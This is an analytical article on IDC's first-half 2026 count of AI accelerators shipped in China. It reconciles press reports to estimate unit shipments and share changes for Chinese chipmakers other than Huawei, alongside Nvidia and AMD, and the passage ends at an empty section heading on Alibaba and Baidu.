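# Chinese AI chipmakers other than Huawei in IDC's data for the first half of 2026

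## What did IDC count, and who are the suppliers besides Nvidia and Huawei?

IDC, an American market-research firm, counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped to data centers in China between January and June 2026. An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running AI models, usually on a card or module that slots into a server. Nvidia, the American company that held more than half of this market in 2025, shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. That gave Nvidia 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

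The other 758,000 units, or 38%, came from Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon, several younger Chinese firms and possibly Nvidia's American rival AMD. All these percentages are shares of the total units shipped in the period, so a cheap, slow card counts as much as an expensive, fast one.

### Where the figures come from

IDC does not appear to have published the report. Reuters saw a copy, and most of the figures in circulation come from its mid-October 2026 story. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, is the fullest retelling. It gives the market total, the split between types of chip and IDC's forecast for the year.

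Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, wrote that its own reporter had also seen IDC's data, in a story that the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) reposted as *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Its numbers for Nvidia and Huawei match those from Reuters, which is some evidence that both used the same table. It also gives a unit count for T-Head, 133,000, where retellings of the Reuters story give only a percentage.

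Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 10)* (2025) cites a public IDC report of October 9, 2025, which put China's market for accelerated servers at $16 billion in the first half of that year. There is no sign of a comparable public release for the first half of 2026, so readers depend on press accounts.

This is largely because IDC sells its data to subscribers. Its rules for quoting that data (IDC, 2025) let clients cite only what they have paid for or what IDC itself has made public. For China, clients that quote competitors' figures must also replace the competitors' names with "Company A", "Company B" and so on. Under these rules, even a chipmaker with a subscription could not issue a press release that ranked its Chinese rivals by name.

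Second-hand figures can also contain errors. The online summary of *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts T-Head and Kunlunxin together ahead of Nvidia. T-Head has 7% and Kunlunxin 4%, so they pass Nvidia's 34% only if Huawei's 28% is added, which is the comparison intended in the body of the article.

### What "shipped" means

The figures appear to come from what IDC calls a tracker, a regularly updated data series on one market. Seminara and Fernandez (2025) write in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* that trackers give market size, vendor shares and forecasts, which clients receive as Excel files and through online query tools. They describe the method only as "proprietary tools and research processes". IDC's products include a Semiannual Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Tracker, which would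 fit a six-month count, but none of the press accounts names the product.

These figures are estimates with a margin of error. In its AI infrastructure tracker, IDC declares a tie when two companies' shares differ by 0.1% or less, which is about 2,000 units in a market of this size. The published shares are rounded to whole percentage points of about 20,000 units each, so a supplier listed at 4% could have shipped anywhere from 70,000 to 90,000 units.

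IDC's rule for when a unit counts as shipped is behind a paywall, in a guide to its server tracker that has a section on "unit recognition". A separate 25-page guide to its categories of accelerated computing costs $7,500 (IDC, 2024). The closest free wording is for personal computers, in an IDC release that EMSNow reprinted, where shipments include those "to distribution channels or end users". If IDC treats accelerators the same way, a card counts once it leaves for a distributor or a server maker, perhaps months before anyone switches it on.

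That gap could be wide in 2026. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) report in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* that server buyers worldwide are securing components and finished systems further in advance because they fear shortages and higher prices. They consider this consistent with a buildup of inventory.

In its server tracker, IDC classes a server as non-accelerated if the buyer adds the accelerators later, and it is unclear whether the China count leaves out such cards. The press accounts also don't explain how IDC records chips that T-Head supplies to Alibaba's own data centers without an ordinary sale. Internal transfers of this kind could make up a large part of the total for two of the four largest suppliers in the remaining 38%.

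### Export controls and Nvidia's number

The US and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales in China. US export controls bar legal sales there of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips. The US has allowed exports of the older H200, and Nvidia has delivered some. China promotes domestic chips and requires companies to get approval before they import even the Nvidia products that US rules permit, as 劉 reports.

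Given those restrictions, 678,000 is surprisingly large. IDC did not specify which products it covers, or whether it includes the Blackwell chips B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), the Chinese portal Phoenix's (凤凰网) summary of the Reuters story. The H200 probably accounts for little of it, since Nvidia executives have said those deliveries bring in less than 1% of the company's data-center revenue. In June, the headline of ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) already put local chipmakers such as Huawei in the lead.

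According to 东方财富网, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told reporters in September that Nvidia's share in China is hard to measure. He also said that, on the data Huawei can collect, its Ascend chips have probably overtaken Nvidia's. Xu has an obvious interest in saying Ascend is ahead, but his point about measurement is harder to dismiss because IDC doesn't explain its total, so outsiders can't check it.

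The uncertainty about Nvidia's figure also affects the smaller suppliers' shares, because IDC's market total includes Nvidia's units. If the true Nvidia figure were half as large, the other suppliers' 758,000 units would make up 45% of the market instead of 38%. Their unit counts would not change, so the counts are safer to rely on than the shares.

### GPUs and other accelerators

IDC sorts accelerators into GPUs and non-GPU accelerators. Engineers first developed GPUs, or graphics processing units, to render images and later adapted them to general calculation. Non-GPU accelerators have a narrower design, centered on the calculations that AI models need. In its server data, IDC calls them "other accelerated" and includes two kinds: ASICs, which serve one purpose and cannot be reconfigured after manufacture, and FPGAs, which the customer can configure. The Chinese products in question are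 essentially all ASICs.

In the first half of 2026, shipments of non-GPU accelerators exceeded those of GPUs for the first time. Suppliers shipped 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators, up almost 80% from a year earlier, and 991,000 GPUs, down 26%. These growth rates imply a total market of about 1.9 million units in the first half of 2025, so the market grew by only about 5% and mainly changed in who supplied the chips.

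Nvidia accounted for the entire decline in GPU shipments. Its shipments fell 44% to 678,000, which implies about 1.2 million a year earlier, out of some 1.34 million GPUs in all. Other companies' GPU shipments more than doubled, from roughly 130,000 to 313,000 in the first half of 2026. The earlier figure is rough because it is the difference between two rounded estimates, but no plausible rounding would turn the increase into a decline.

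The same subtraction divides the remaining 38%, or 758,000 units, by type of chip. Subtracting Huawei's 572,000 units from the non-GPU class leaves about 444,000. Adding the 313,000 GPUs from companies other than Nvidia gives the total, to within rounding. Nearly three-fifths of the units from suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei are therefore of the narrower, non-GPU design.

IDC also reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together hold 95% of the non-GPU class, which would be about 965,000 units. Their individual figures add up to only about 885,000, or 87%. The gap is too large to come from rounding, and no press account explains it.

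People in the industry often match GPUs to training and non-GPU chips to inference, though the match is loose. Training builds a model from data and can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and its cost recurs with every use. It suits narrower designs because a chip that repeats the same sort of calculation all day can do without some of a GPU's flexibility. The consultancy Deloitte, cited by 虎嗅网, expects inference to take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. A chip in the non-GPU class may also be meant for training. Huawei, whose chips IDC puts in that class, sells one version of its latest Ascend chip for inference and plans to ship systems with another version for training around the end of the year.

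The shift extends beyond China. Stolarski and colleagues found that worldwide revenue from servers with non-GPU accelerators more than tripled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $27.5 billion, while unit shipments of GPU servers fell by 10.8%. GPU servers still brought in far more revenue, at $87.4 billion.

IDC forecasts that accelerator shipments in China will rise 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments will fall 9%. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports that an earlier IDC report, which Reuters also saw, counted about 4 million "AI accelerator cards" in 2025. If the two reports count the same thing, the forecast implies nearly 4.8 million units in 2026. About 2.75 million of those would have to ship in the second half, over a third more than in the first.

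### The other suppliers

The Chinese companies in the remaining 38% fall into three rough groups, according to how they came to sell accelerators.

T-Head and Kunlunxin began with in-house chips, which a company or its subsidiary designs and then uses in its own cloud and products.

- T-Head is Alibaba's chip-design subsidiary and, with 7% of the market, the largest supplier after Nvidia and Huawei. Its accelerators carry the name Zhenwu.
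- Kunlunxin, with 4%, is Baidu's chip subsidiary. Its P800 chip handles most of Baidu's own inference.

Cambricon and Hygon are independent designers that have traded on the Shanghai stock exchange for years. Neither has a parent with a large cloud business, so they have always had to find outside customers.

- Cambricon, with 5%, sells almost nothing but data-center chips. TrendForce, a market-research firm, puts its "cloud" products at 99.98% of revenue in the first half of 2026.
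- Hygon, with 3%, designs general-purpose server processors as well as accelerators.

The younger firms are smaller, and several of them have only recently sold shares to the public.

- Moore Threads designs GPUs, and the Chinese press often calls it "China's Nvidia". Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million), more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).
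- MetaX designs GPUs for data centers. It was among eight companies whose chips passed an official Chinese security evaluation in September, as a broker's note records in 东方财富网's *中原证券：国产芯片发布计划大幅提前 算力投入呈现加速趋势* (2026).
- Iluvatar CoreX, another GPU designer, passed the same evaluation.
- Biren, which also passed, makes GPUs too. Its managers told a Goldman Sachs conference in May that Chinese cloud companies were keen to test new domestic ones, because they could not get enough computing power.
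- Enflame builds accelerators mainly for the internet company Tencent, which owns 20% of it and provided 84% of its revenue in 2025.

Enflame is hard to classify because it is a separate company with its own stock listing but depends on one large customer, much as an in-house supplier does.

IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and nine of them shipped more than they had a year earlier. The press accounts name only six: Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and Enflame are likely candidates for four of the other five places, but no account confirms this or identifies the two companies whose shipments did not grow.

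## How does the remaining 38% divide among suppliers?

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon shipped roughly half of the remaining 38%. The other half, about 19% of the whole market, came from suppliers whose shares the press has not reported. Of these companies, only T-Head has a published unit count, so most of the figures below are ranges.

| Supplier | Share of the market | Units, January to June 2026 | Share of the remaining 38% |
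|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 7% | 133,000 | 18% |
| Cambricon | 5% | 90,000 to 100,000 | 12% to 13% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | 70,000 to 90,000 | 9% to 12% |
| Hygon | 3% | 50,000 to 70,000 | 7% to 9% |
| Unnamed remainder | about 19% | 365,000 to 415,000 | 48% to 55% |
| Moore Threads (part of the unnamed remainder) | no published share | 50,000 to 70,000 | 7% to 9% |
| All suppliers except Nvidia and Huawei | 38% | 758,000 | 100% |

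### From percentages to units

The rounded shares in the Reuters story, which TechNode repeats, imply about 70,000 to 90,000 units for Kunlunxin, 50,000 to 70,000 for Hygon and 90,000 to 110,000 for Cambricon. These ranges allow for a rounding error of half a percentage point either way.

A Southern Metropolis Daily story reposted by 东方财富网 lists Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads after T-Head and puts each of the four between 50,000 and 100,000 units. This lowers Cambricon's upper limit to 100,000 but doesn't change the ranges for Kunlunxin and Hygon.

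It also gives the only figure for Moore Threads, which the retellings of the Reuters story omit. The newspaper seems to list the companies by size, since the first three are in the same order as their shares. If so, Moore Threads shipped at least 50,000 units and no more than Hygon's 70,000.

The two accounts are consistent enough to combine. T-Head's 133,000 units are 6.6% of the market, which rounds to the 7% Reuters reported, and the newspaper's range of 50,000 to 100,000 units fits the other three published shares.

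The order of the suppliers is more certain than the gaps between them. T-Head shipped at least 33,000 more units than Cambricon. Cambricon's lead over Kunlunxin could be anything up to 30,000 units, and Kunlunxin's lead over Hygon could be anything up to 40,000.

The summary on 虎嗅网 wrongly puts T-Head and Kunlunxin together ahead of Nvidia. The two shipped between 203,000 and 223,000 units combined, about a third of Nvidia's total.

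### The unnamed remainder

The size of the unnamed remainder follows by subtraction:

- Taking T-Head's 133,000 units from 758,000 leaves 625,000.
- If Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon were all at the top of their ranges, they shipped 260,000 between them, which leaves 365,000.
- If all three were at the bottom, they shipped 210,000, which leaves 415,000.

Even the lower figure is more than T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped together, so the remainder is too large to treat as a rounding error or attribute to scattered tiny startups.

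Moore Threads accounts for 50,000 to 70,000 of the remaining units, which leaves 295,000 to 365,000 without a named supplier. Some of these must come from the five other Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are the safest guesses for two of the five, because Khaleej Times lists both among the Chinese vendors in IDC's data for 2025. Biren and Enflame are also likely because both are established makers of data-center chips, though this is weaker evidence.

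AMD is the other obvious candidate. IDC's total for 2025 covered Nvidia, the Chinese chipmakers and AMD, which accounted for about 160,000 cards, and there is no sign that IDC dropped AMD from the 2026 count. But none of the accounts gives AMD's figure for the first half of 2026. The lists of suppliers in 劉, 凤凰网 and TechNode end with Hygon, and the list in Southern Metropolis Daily ends with Moore Threads.

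If the newspaper named every company that shipped 50,000 to 100,000 units, the five Chinese firms left out of the press accounts each shipped fewer than 50,000, and together fewer than 250,000. At least 45,000 units must then have come from other suppliers, most probably AMD.

This assumes the newspaper's list is complete, but the newspaper might have named only the better-known companies. If the five could instead each have shipped as many units as Moore Threads, they could account for everything without AMD, but only by averaging about 60,000 units each in six months. MetaX shipped about 66,000 in all of 2025, if its 4% of Chinese vendors' shipments is a fair guide, and Iluvatar CoreX about 50,000. Five companies like these seem unlikely to have averaged 60,000 each in half a year, so AMD or some other supplier probably shipped a meaningful number.

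Chinese companies that IDC does not track are another possibility. According to 虎嗅网's *国产GPU的“信创替补”时代结束了* (2026), more than ten chipmakers compete for the capacity that Huawei and Cambricon don't use at SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer. IDC lists only nine other Chinese suppliers. However, some of the competing chipmakers may not have shipped anything yet, and it is unclear whether IDC's market total includes companies outside its list of 11.

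Tencent may or may not be on the list. In July it introduced the second version of its in-house chip, Zixiao, and it plans to deploy 100,000 cards around the end of the year. Those cards are too late for the first-half data, but Tencent may have installed some of the earlier version in that period.

The ranking of the smaller firms could also change quickly. 虎嗅网 cites a Reuters report that Iluvatar CoreX was negotiating to sell 50,000 chips to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That sale alone would about equal the lower bound for Moore Threads' shipments in the whole half-year.

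### The 95% claim

According to 劉, IDC credits Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 95% of the non-GPU market, which would be 965,000 of the 1.016 million units in that class. The four companies' individual figures add up to less. Huawei's 572,000 units and T-Head's 133,000 make 705,000, and the ranges above for Kunlunxin and Cambricon add 160,000 to 190,000. The total is 865,000 to 895,000, or 85% to 88% of the class, even if every unit from the four companies is non-GPU.

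Kunlunxin and Cambricon would have had to ship 260,000 units between them to close the gap. The range given by Southern Metropolis Daily allows them at most 200,000, even ignoring their published shares. So at least one published figure must not mean what it appears to mean.

The 95% could measure revenue. 劉 writes only of the "market", and Huawei and the other large suppliers could have a bigger share of spending than of units if their products cost more than those of the smaller firms. 虎嗅网 describes the figure as about 95% of shipments, but both accounts seem to come from the same IDC report, and "shipments" could be 虎嗅网's own interpretation.

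IDC may also have calculated the 95% share on a smaller base. If the four companies' 865,000 to 895,000 units are 95% of that base, it is about 910,000 to 940,000 units, or about 75,000 to 105,000 fewer than the published total for the class. The base might be that size if it excluded FPGAs or suppliers outside IDC's list, or if it covered a different period.

A third explanation is that secondhand reports left out a supplier. Adding Hygon can bring the total to exactly 95%, but the match is probably a coincidence. It requires Hygon, Kunlunxin and Cambricon all to be at the top of their ranges. It also requires IDC to class Hygon's accelerators as non-GPU, which would be odd because their design is closely related to a GPU.

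Nothing published so far settles which of these is right. The choice mainly affects the estimate for the smaller suppliers. Companies other than the big four shipped between 121,000 and 151,000 non-GPU accelerators if the unit counts are right, but only about 50,000 if the 95% is right and refers to units. Enflame probably belongs in this group, although the Chinese press often calls its products GPUs. At fewer than 50,000 units per company, it would take at least three suppliers to reach the larger estimate.

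The GPU figures do not depend on the disputed percentage. Companies other than Nvidia shipped about 313,000 GPUs. If all of Hygon's and Moore Threads' chips are GPUs, the remaining companies shipped 173,000 to 213,000. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and AMD probably shipped most of these, in unknown proportions.

### The 64% claim

The published shares of the five largest Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, add up to 47% of the market. *AI芯片行业* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial research outlet 金证研 on the portal CNFOL (中金在线), puts the share of all Chinese suppliers at about 64% in the first half of 2026, but shows no calculation.

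On a market of 2.008 million units, 64% is about 1.285 million. That is also almost exactly the most that the 11 companies on IDC's list could have shipped, if the newspaper's band is complete:

| Supplier | Highest possible units |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 133,000 |
| Cambricon | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 90,000 |
| Hygon | 70,000 |
| Moore Threads | 70,000 |
| Five other Chinese firms, at 50,000 each | 250,000 |
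| Total | 1,285,000 |

A figure that is possible only if every smaller firm was at its limit looks suspicious. Iluvatar CoreX, for instance, would have had to ship at about twice its average pace for 2025, and MetaX at about one and a half times its own.

If Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads each shipped the middle of their ranges and the other five firms averaged 25,000 units, the Chinese share would drop to 56%, but about 205,000 units would be left for AMD and anyone else. That is more in six months than IDC counted for AMD in all of 2025, so low estimates for the small Chinese firms are also a problem, unless Chinese companies outside IDC's list shipped a lot.

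If every supplier other than Nvidia and AMD is Chinese, as in IDC's data for 2025, the Chinese share is 66% minus AMD's share. A Chinese share of 64% would then mean AMD supplied about 45,000 units, a little over half its six-month average in 2025. That fall would be about as steep as Nvidia's. It is plausible because AMD is also subject to US export controls, but no published figure confirms it.

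The article's author may have combined press stories rather than read the IDC report. The sentence about the 11 suppliers expands "IDC" as "internet data center", another common meaning of the abbreviation in China, and someone reading the report would be unlikely to make that mistake. The author could have reached 64% by subtracting Nvidia's 34% and a guess of 2% for AMD from 100%.

The article also gives a similar-sounding but much lower figure, saying China's self-sufficiency in AI chips should rise above 40% in 2026. Southern Metropolis Daily cites a comparable Morgan Stanley estimate of 45% in 2026, up from 35% in 2025. These are probably not shares of the units IDC counts, because Chinese vendors had 41% in IDC's 2025 count, compared with Morgan Stanley's 35% for that year. Neither account explains how the self-sufficiency rate is calculated, so it can't be used to confirm or refute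 the 64%.

Chinese suppliers' share of the market is safer to give as a range, from 58% to 66%, because it depends on how many units AMD shipped in the first half. The share was 66% if AMD shipped nothing and 58% if it shipped 160,000 units, as many as in all of 2025. If AMD kept to its average pace for 2025, the share was 62%.

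## How did each supplier's share change from 2025?

Suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei held about 25% of the Chinese market in 2025 and 38% in the first half of 2026. T-Head, the largest of them, did not gain share. Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon gained one or two percentage points each. The other 8 to 10 of the 13 points went to companies whose 2026 shares the press has not reported.

### IDC's figures for 2025

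IDC counted roughly 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million of them, or 55%, according to a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times in April 2026. Its share had already fallen steeply from the 95% it claimed before US sanctions, a figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. AMD shipped roughly 160,000 cards, or 4%.

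Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million cards, or 41% of the total. Huawei shipped 812,000 of these, T-Head 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon 116,000 each. Tom's Hardware gives 256,000 for T-Head, but it probably swapped two digits when retelling the same Reuters story. The difference would change T-Head's share by only 0.2 percentage points.

For three more companies, the story gives percentages instead of units: 5% for Hygon, 4% for MetaX and 3% for Iluvatar CoreX. These 2025 figures are shares of what Chinese suppliers shipped, while the 2026 percentages are shares of the whole market. Hygon therefore gained share even though its percentage is 5% for 2025 and 3% for 2026.

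After conversion to the same basis as the 2026 figures, Hygon's 2025 share was about 2.1% of the whole market (82,000 cards), MetaX's was 1.6% (66,000) and Iluvatar CoreX's was 1.2% (50,000). The unconverted percentages could not be shares of the whole market. If they were, Hygon would have shipped about 200,000 cards, well ahead of Kunlunxin and Cambricon, which IDC ranks joint third among Chinese suppliers. The seven named Chinese companies would also have shipped about 1.79 million cards, more than IDC's total for all Chinese suppliers.

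Besides the cards from these seven companies, about 143,000 Chinese cards shipped in 2025 have no named supplier. Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame probably shipped many of them.

| Supplier | Units in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share, January to June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 34% | −21 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% | +8 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 0 |
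| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% | 5% | about +2 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 2.9% | 4% | about +1 |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 2.1% | 3% | about +1 |
| Unnamed remainder | about 418,000 | 10% | about 19% | +8 to +10 |
| AMD (part of the unnamed remainder) | 160,000 | 4% | not published | unknown |
| MetaX (part of the unnamed remainder) | about 66,000 | 1.6% | not published | unknown |
| Iluvatar CoreX (part of the unnamed remainder) | about 50,000 | 1.2% | not published | unknown |
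| Other Chinese suppliers (part of the unnamed remainder) | about 143,000 | 3.6% | not published | unknown |
| All suppliers except Nvidia and Huawei | about 998,000 | 25% | 38% | +13 |

The "unnamed remainder" covers the same companies in both years so that the two figures are comparable. It therefore includes the three companies whose figures are known for 2025 but not for 2026.

### Who replaced Nvidia's lost shipments

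IDC counted 2.008 million units in the first half of 2026, almost exactly half of its total for 2025. The market was therefore no larger than in an average six months of 2025, so some suppliers' gains in units were matched by others' losses.

Compared with the average half-year of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 422,000 fewer units, Huawei shipped 166,000 more, and all the other suppliers together shipped 259,000 more. Those other suppliers replaced about three-fifths of Nvidia's lost volume, although most coverage of the IDC report focused on competition between Nvidia and Huawei.

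T-Head contributed almost nothing to the increase of 259,000 units. It shipped 133,000 in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 132,500 per half-year in 2025. Cambricon contributed 32,000 to 42,000, and Kunlunxin and Hygon somewhat less. The unnamed suppliers contributed the other 156,000 to 206,000. In six months these companies shipped nearly as many accelerators as they had in all of 2025.

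AMD's shipments make it harder to tell how much of that growth came from Chinese companies. Even if AMD shipped 160,000 units in the first half of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, the unnamed Chinese companies would have shipped at least 205,000, compared with an average of about 129,000 per half-year in 2025. The Chinese companies' growth would be faster still if AMD shipped fewer units than that.

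Moore Threads accounts for some of the increase. The 2025 story does not mention it, and if that story lists suppliers by size, Moore Threads shipped no more than Iluvatar CoreX, or at most about 58,000 cards that year. It shipped at least 50,000 in the first half of 2026. But even if it shipped none in 2025 and 70,000 in the first half of 2026, more than half of the remainder's growth came from other companies.

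### Growth in share and growth in units

A supplier's share can rise without any extra sales if a large competitor sells less. A company that ships 100 units in a market of 1,000 has a 10% share. If a competitor then ships 200 fewer units and nobody else changes, the company's 100 units are a 12.5% share.

If Nvidia had kept shipping 1.1 million units per half-year and the other suppliers had shipped what they actually did, the market would have been about 2.43 million units in the first half of 2026. Suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei would have had 31% of it instead of 38%. By this calculation, about half of their 13-point gain came from their own growth and half from Nvidia's decline.

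The split differs a lot between companies:

- T-Head would have slipped from 6.6% to 5.5%. Its share held steady only because Nvidia's fell.
- Kunlunxin would have had between 2.9% and 3.7%, so it might have gained nothing.
- Cambricon would have had around 4%, still a clear gain on 2.9%.
- The unnamed remainder would have had 15% to 17%, up from 10%.

This calculation does not predict what would have happened. Some customers bought Chinese accelerators because they couldn't get Nvidia's, so the Chinese companies would probably have sold fewer if Nvidia had sold more.

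Counting only Chinese suppliers' shipments removes the effect of Nvidia's sales on the shares. Chinese suppliers shipped between 1.17 million and 1.33 million units in the first half of 2026, depending on how many of the remaining units were AMD's. T-Head's share of these shipments was 10% to 11%, down from 16% in 2025. Huawei's was 43% to 49%, compared with 49% in 2025, so Huawei at best kept pace with the other Chinese suppliers as a group. Cambricon's was 7% to 9%, compared with 7% in 2025. Of the four named smaller suppliers, only Cambricon probably gained on its Chinese competitors, and only slightly.

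### The first half of 2025

The growth rates in 劉 imply that the market was about 1.9 million units in the first half of 2025 and that Nvidia supplied about 1.2 million of them, a share of roughly 64%. They also imply about 570,000 non-GPU accelerators. Nvidia's share therefore fell by about 30 points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, compared with 21 points when measured against the full year 2025.

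Huawei's figure is less exact. The English accounts give "more than 300,000" for the first half of 2025, which suggests a number just above 300,000. The Chinese accounts, including 凤凰网, have 30多万, which can mean anything from 300,000 to just under 400,000. Allowing for that and for rounding in the growth rates, the suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped 270,000 to 430,000 units, or 14% to 22% of the market. A year later they shipped 758,000, 1.8 to 2.8 times as many.

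IDC's public release of October 2025 provides only a weak check on these totals. Caixin's summary puts the accelerated server market at $16 billion but gives no accelerator count or figures for individual suppliers. Dividing $16 billion by 1.9 million units gives about $8,400 of server revenue per accelerator. That amount also covers the rest of the server, which implies that many cards were inexpensive or that the count includes cards sold outside the servers in the $16 billion. This calculation rules out a gross error in the 1.9 million figure but can't confirm it.

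The release also reported that the market's value had more than doubled in a year. The market grew by only about 5% in units over the following year.

### Do the two IDC reports cover the same market?

These comparisons assume that IDC counted the same things in both reports, but the press accounts describe the counts differently. Khaleej Times calls the 2025 market the "AI accelerator server market" and counts cards. TechNode calls the 2026 market the "data-center AI accelerator market", and 劉 counts chips.

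IDC probably did not change its unit from cards to chips, a change that would matter because some cards carry more than one chip. The Southern Metropolis Daily reporter who saw the 2026 data gives the range for Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads in cards, in the story on 东方财富网. The journalists who write "chips" seem to be using the word loosely.

The word "server" is a more serious concern because, under the definitions in Seminara and Fernandez, a server does not become accelerated when the buyer adds a card later. If the 2025 report followed that rule and the 2026 report counted all data-center accelerators, the 2026 report would include separately sold cards that the 2025 report left out. Some suppliers might then appear to have grown only because the definition changed.

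The growth rates in the 2026 report partly test whether it covers a much wider market than the earlier report, since they presumably use the 2026 definition for both years. They imply a total of 1.9 million units for the first half of 2025, which is 47% of the 4 million in the earlier report for the whole year. The proportion is 55% for Nvidia and between 37% and 49% for Huawei. If the 2026 report covered a much wider market, these half-year figures would look too large beside the full-year ones, and they don't.

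The two reports' figures by product class are also consistent. Subtracting Huawei's units from the non-GPU shipments of about 570,000 in the first half of 2025 leaves 170,000 to 270,000. That is plausible for T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon, which together shipped 497,000 in all of 2025. The reports probably cover the same market or nearly the same one, though this comparison could miss a small difference in scope. Such a difference would matter most for Kunlunxin's and Hygon's gains of one percentage point each.

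DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher that also does market research, expects Chinese suppliers to ship 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2026, up 136% from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million. Much of the gap may exist because DIGITIMES counts only high-end chips, in which case a large share of the cards IDC counts are slower. Because the definitions differ, comparing one firm's 2025 figure with the other's 2026 figure could hide or exaggerate several years of growth.

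### When the smaller suppliers grew

If the two reports cover the same market, subtracting the first-half figures for 2025 from the full-year figures gives a rough estimate for the second half.

| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.2 million | about 1 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 300,000 to 400,000 | 410,000 to 510,000 | 572,000 |
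| All other suppliers | 270,000 to 430,000 | 570,000 to 730,000 | 758,000 |
| Whole market | 1.9 million | 2.1 million | 2.008 million |
| Share of all other suppliers | 14% to 22% | 27% to 35% | 38% |

The smaller suppliers' growth was well under way before 2026. If Huawei shipped about 350,000 units in early 2025, the middle of its range, the others' shipments rose from roughly 340,000 to 660,000 within the year and then to 758,000, with most of the increase coming in the second half of 2025. If Huawei's shipments were at the bottom of its range, the others' growth was spread more evenly.

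The GPU figures support the same conclusion and do not depend on Huawei's. GPU makers other than Nvidia shipped only about 130,000 units in the first half of 2025. Over the whole year, AMD, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX alone shipped about 358,000. If IDC counts Hygon's accelerators as GPUs, these four must have shipped at least about 230,000 in the second half. Shipments by all GPU makers except Nvidia then reached 313,000 in early 2026.

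This timing fits the history of the export rules reported by Tom's Hardware. In April 2025 the US government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July, but Chinese companies were then told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips. In December the US allowed sales of the more powerful H200, but Chinese companies couldn't order it until several months later, and then only for certain institutions and uses.

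AMD may account for part of the jump. Its MI308 was under the US ban for about three months, mostly in the first half of 2025, so AMD may have shipped most of its 160,000 cards in the second half. No published figure splits AMD's 2025 shipments between the two halves, so it is unclear how much of the smaller suppliers' growth in late 2025 came from AMD's return.

IDC's forecast for the rest of 2026 suggests that the market will not keep changing at this speed. The 2025 figures imply that suppliers shipped between 2.56 million and 2.7 million GPUs. A 9% fall would bring the 2026 total to between 2.33 million and 2.46 million, requiring at least 1.34 million in the second half, over a third more than in the first. GPUs would then make up about half of the market in both halves. The forecast does not show whether Nvidia or the Chinese GPU makers would supply the increase, which would determine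 whether the 38% grows or shrinks.

### Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers grew

The press accounts do not name the two suppliers that did not grow. Among those with published figures, T-Head comes closest to being a candidate. It shipped 133,000 units in the first half of 2026 and 265,000 in all of 2025, so it did not grow year on year if it shipped at least 133,000 of those in the first half of 2025. But the market, and especially Chinese suppliers, shipped more in the second half of that year. If T-Head did too, its shipments grew from the first half of 2025 and were flat or down from the second.

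The other suppliers are less likely to have shipped the same number or fewer than in the first half of 2025. For that to be true, Cambricon would have had to ship more than three-quarters of its 2025 total in that half, and Kunlunxin at least 60%.

Company accounts don't identify the two either. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren all reported sharply higher revenue for the first half of 2026, according to a September article from Southern Metropolis Daily on 东方财富网. TMTPost's *国产AI芯片大卖，上半年谁真正赚到了钱？* (2026) puts the combined revenue of those six and Enflame at about 21.46 billion yuan, nearly twice the year-earlier figure. TMTPost also writes that revenue rose "almost" across the board. If "almost" is meant literally, Enflame is the exception, since Southern Metropolis Daily reports growth at the other six, but the wording may just be loose.

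A supplier's revenue can rise even if it ships fewer accelerators, because it may have moved to a more expensive product. Hygon's revenue also includes its general-purpose server processors. The two suppliers that did not grow could therefore be among the companies that reported record sales, or firms on IDC's list that the press has never named.

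## How do Alibaba and Baidu sell chips they first built for themselves?

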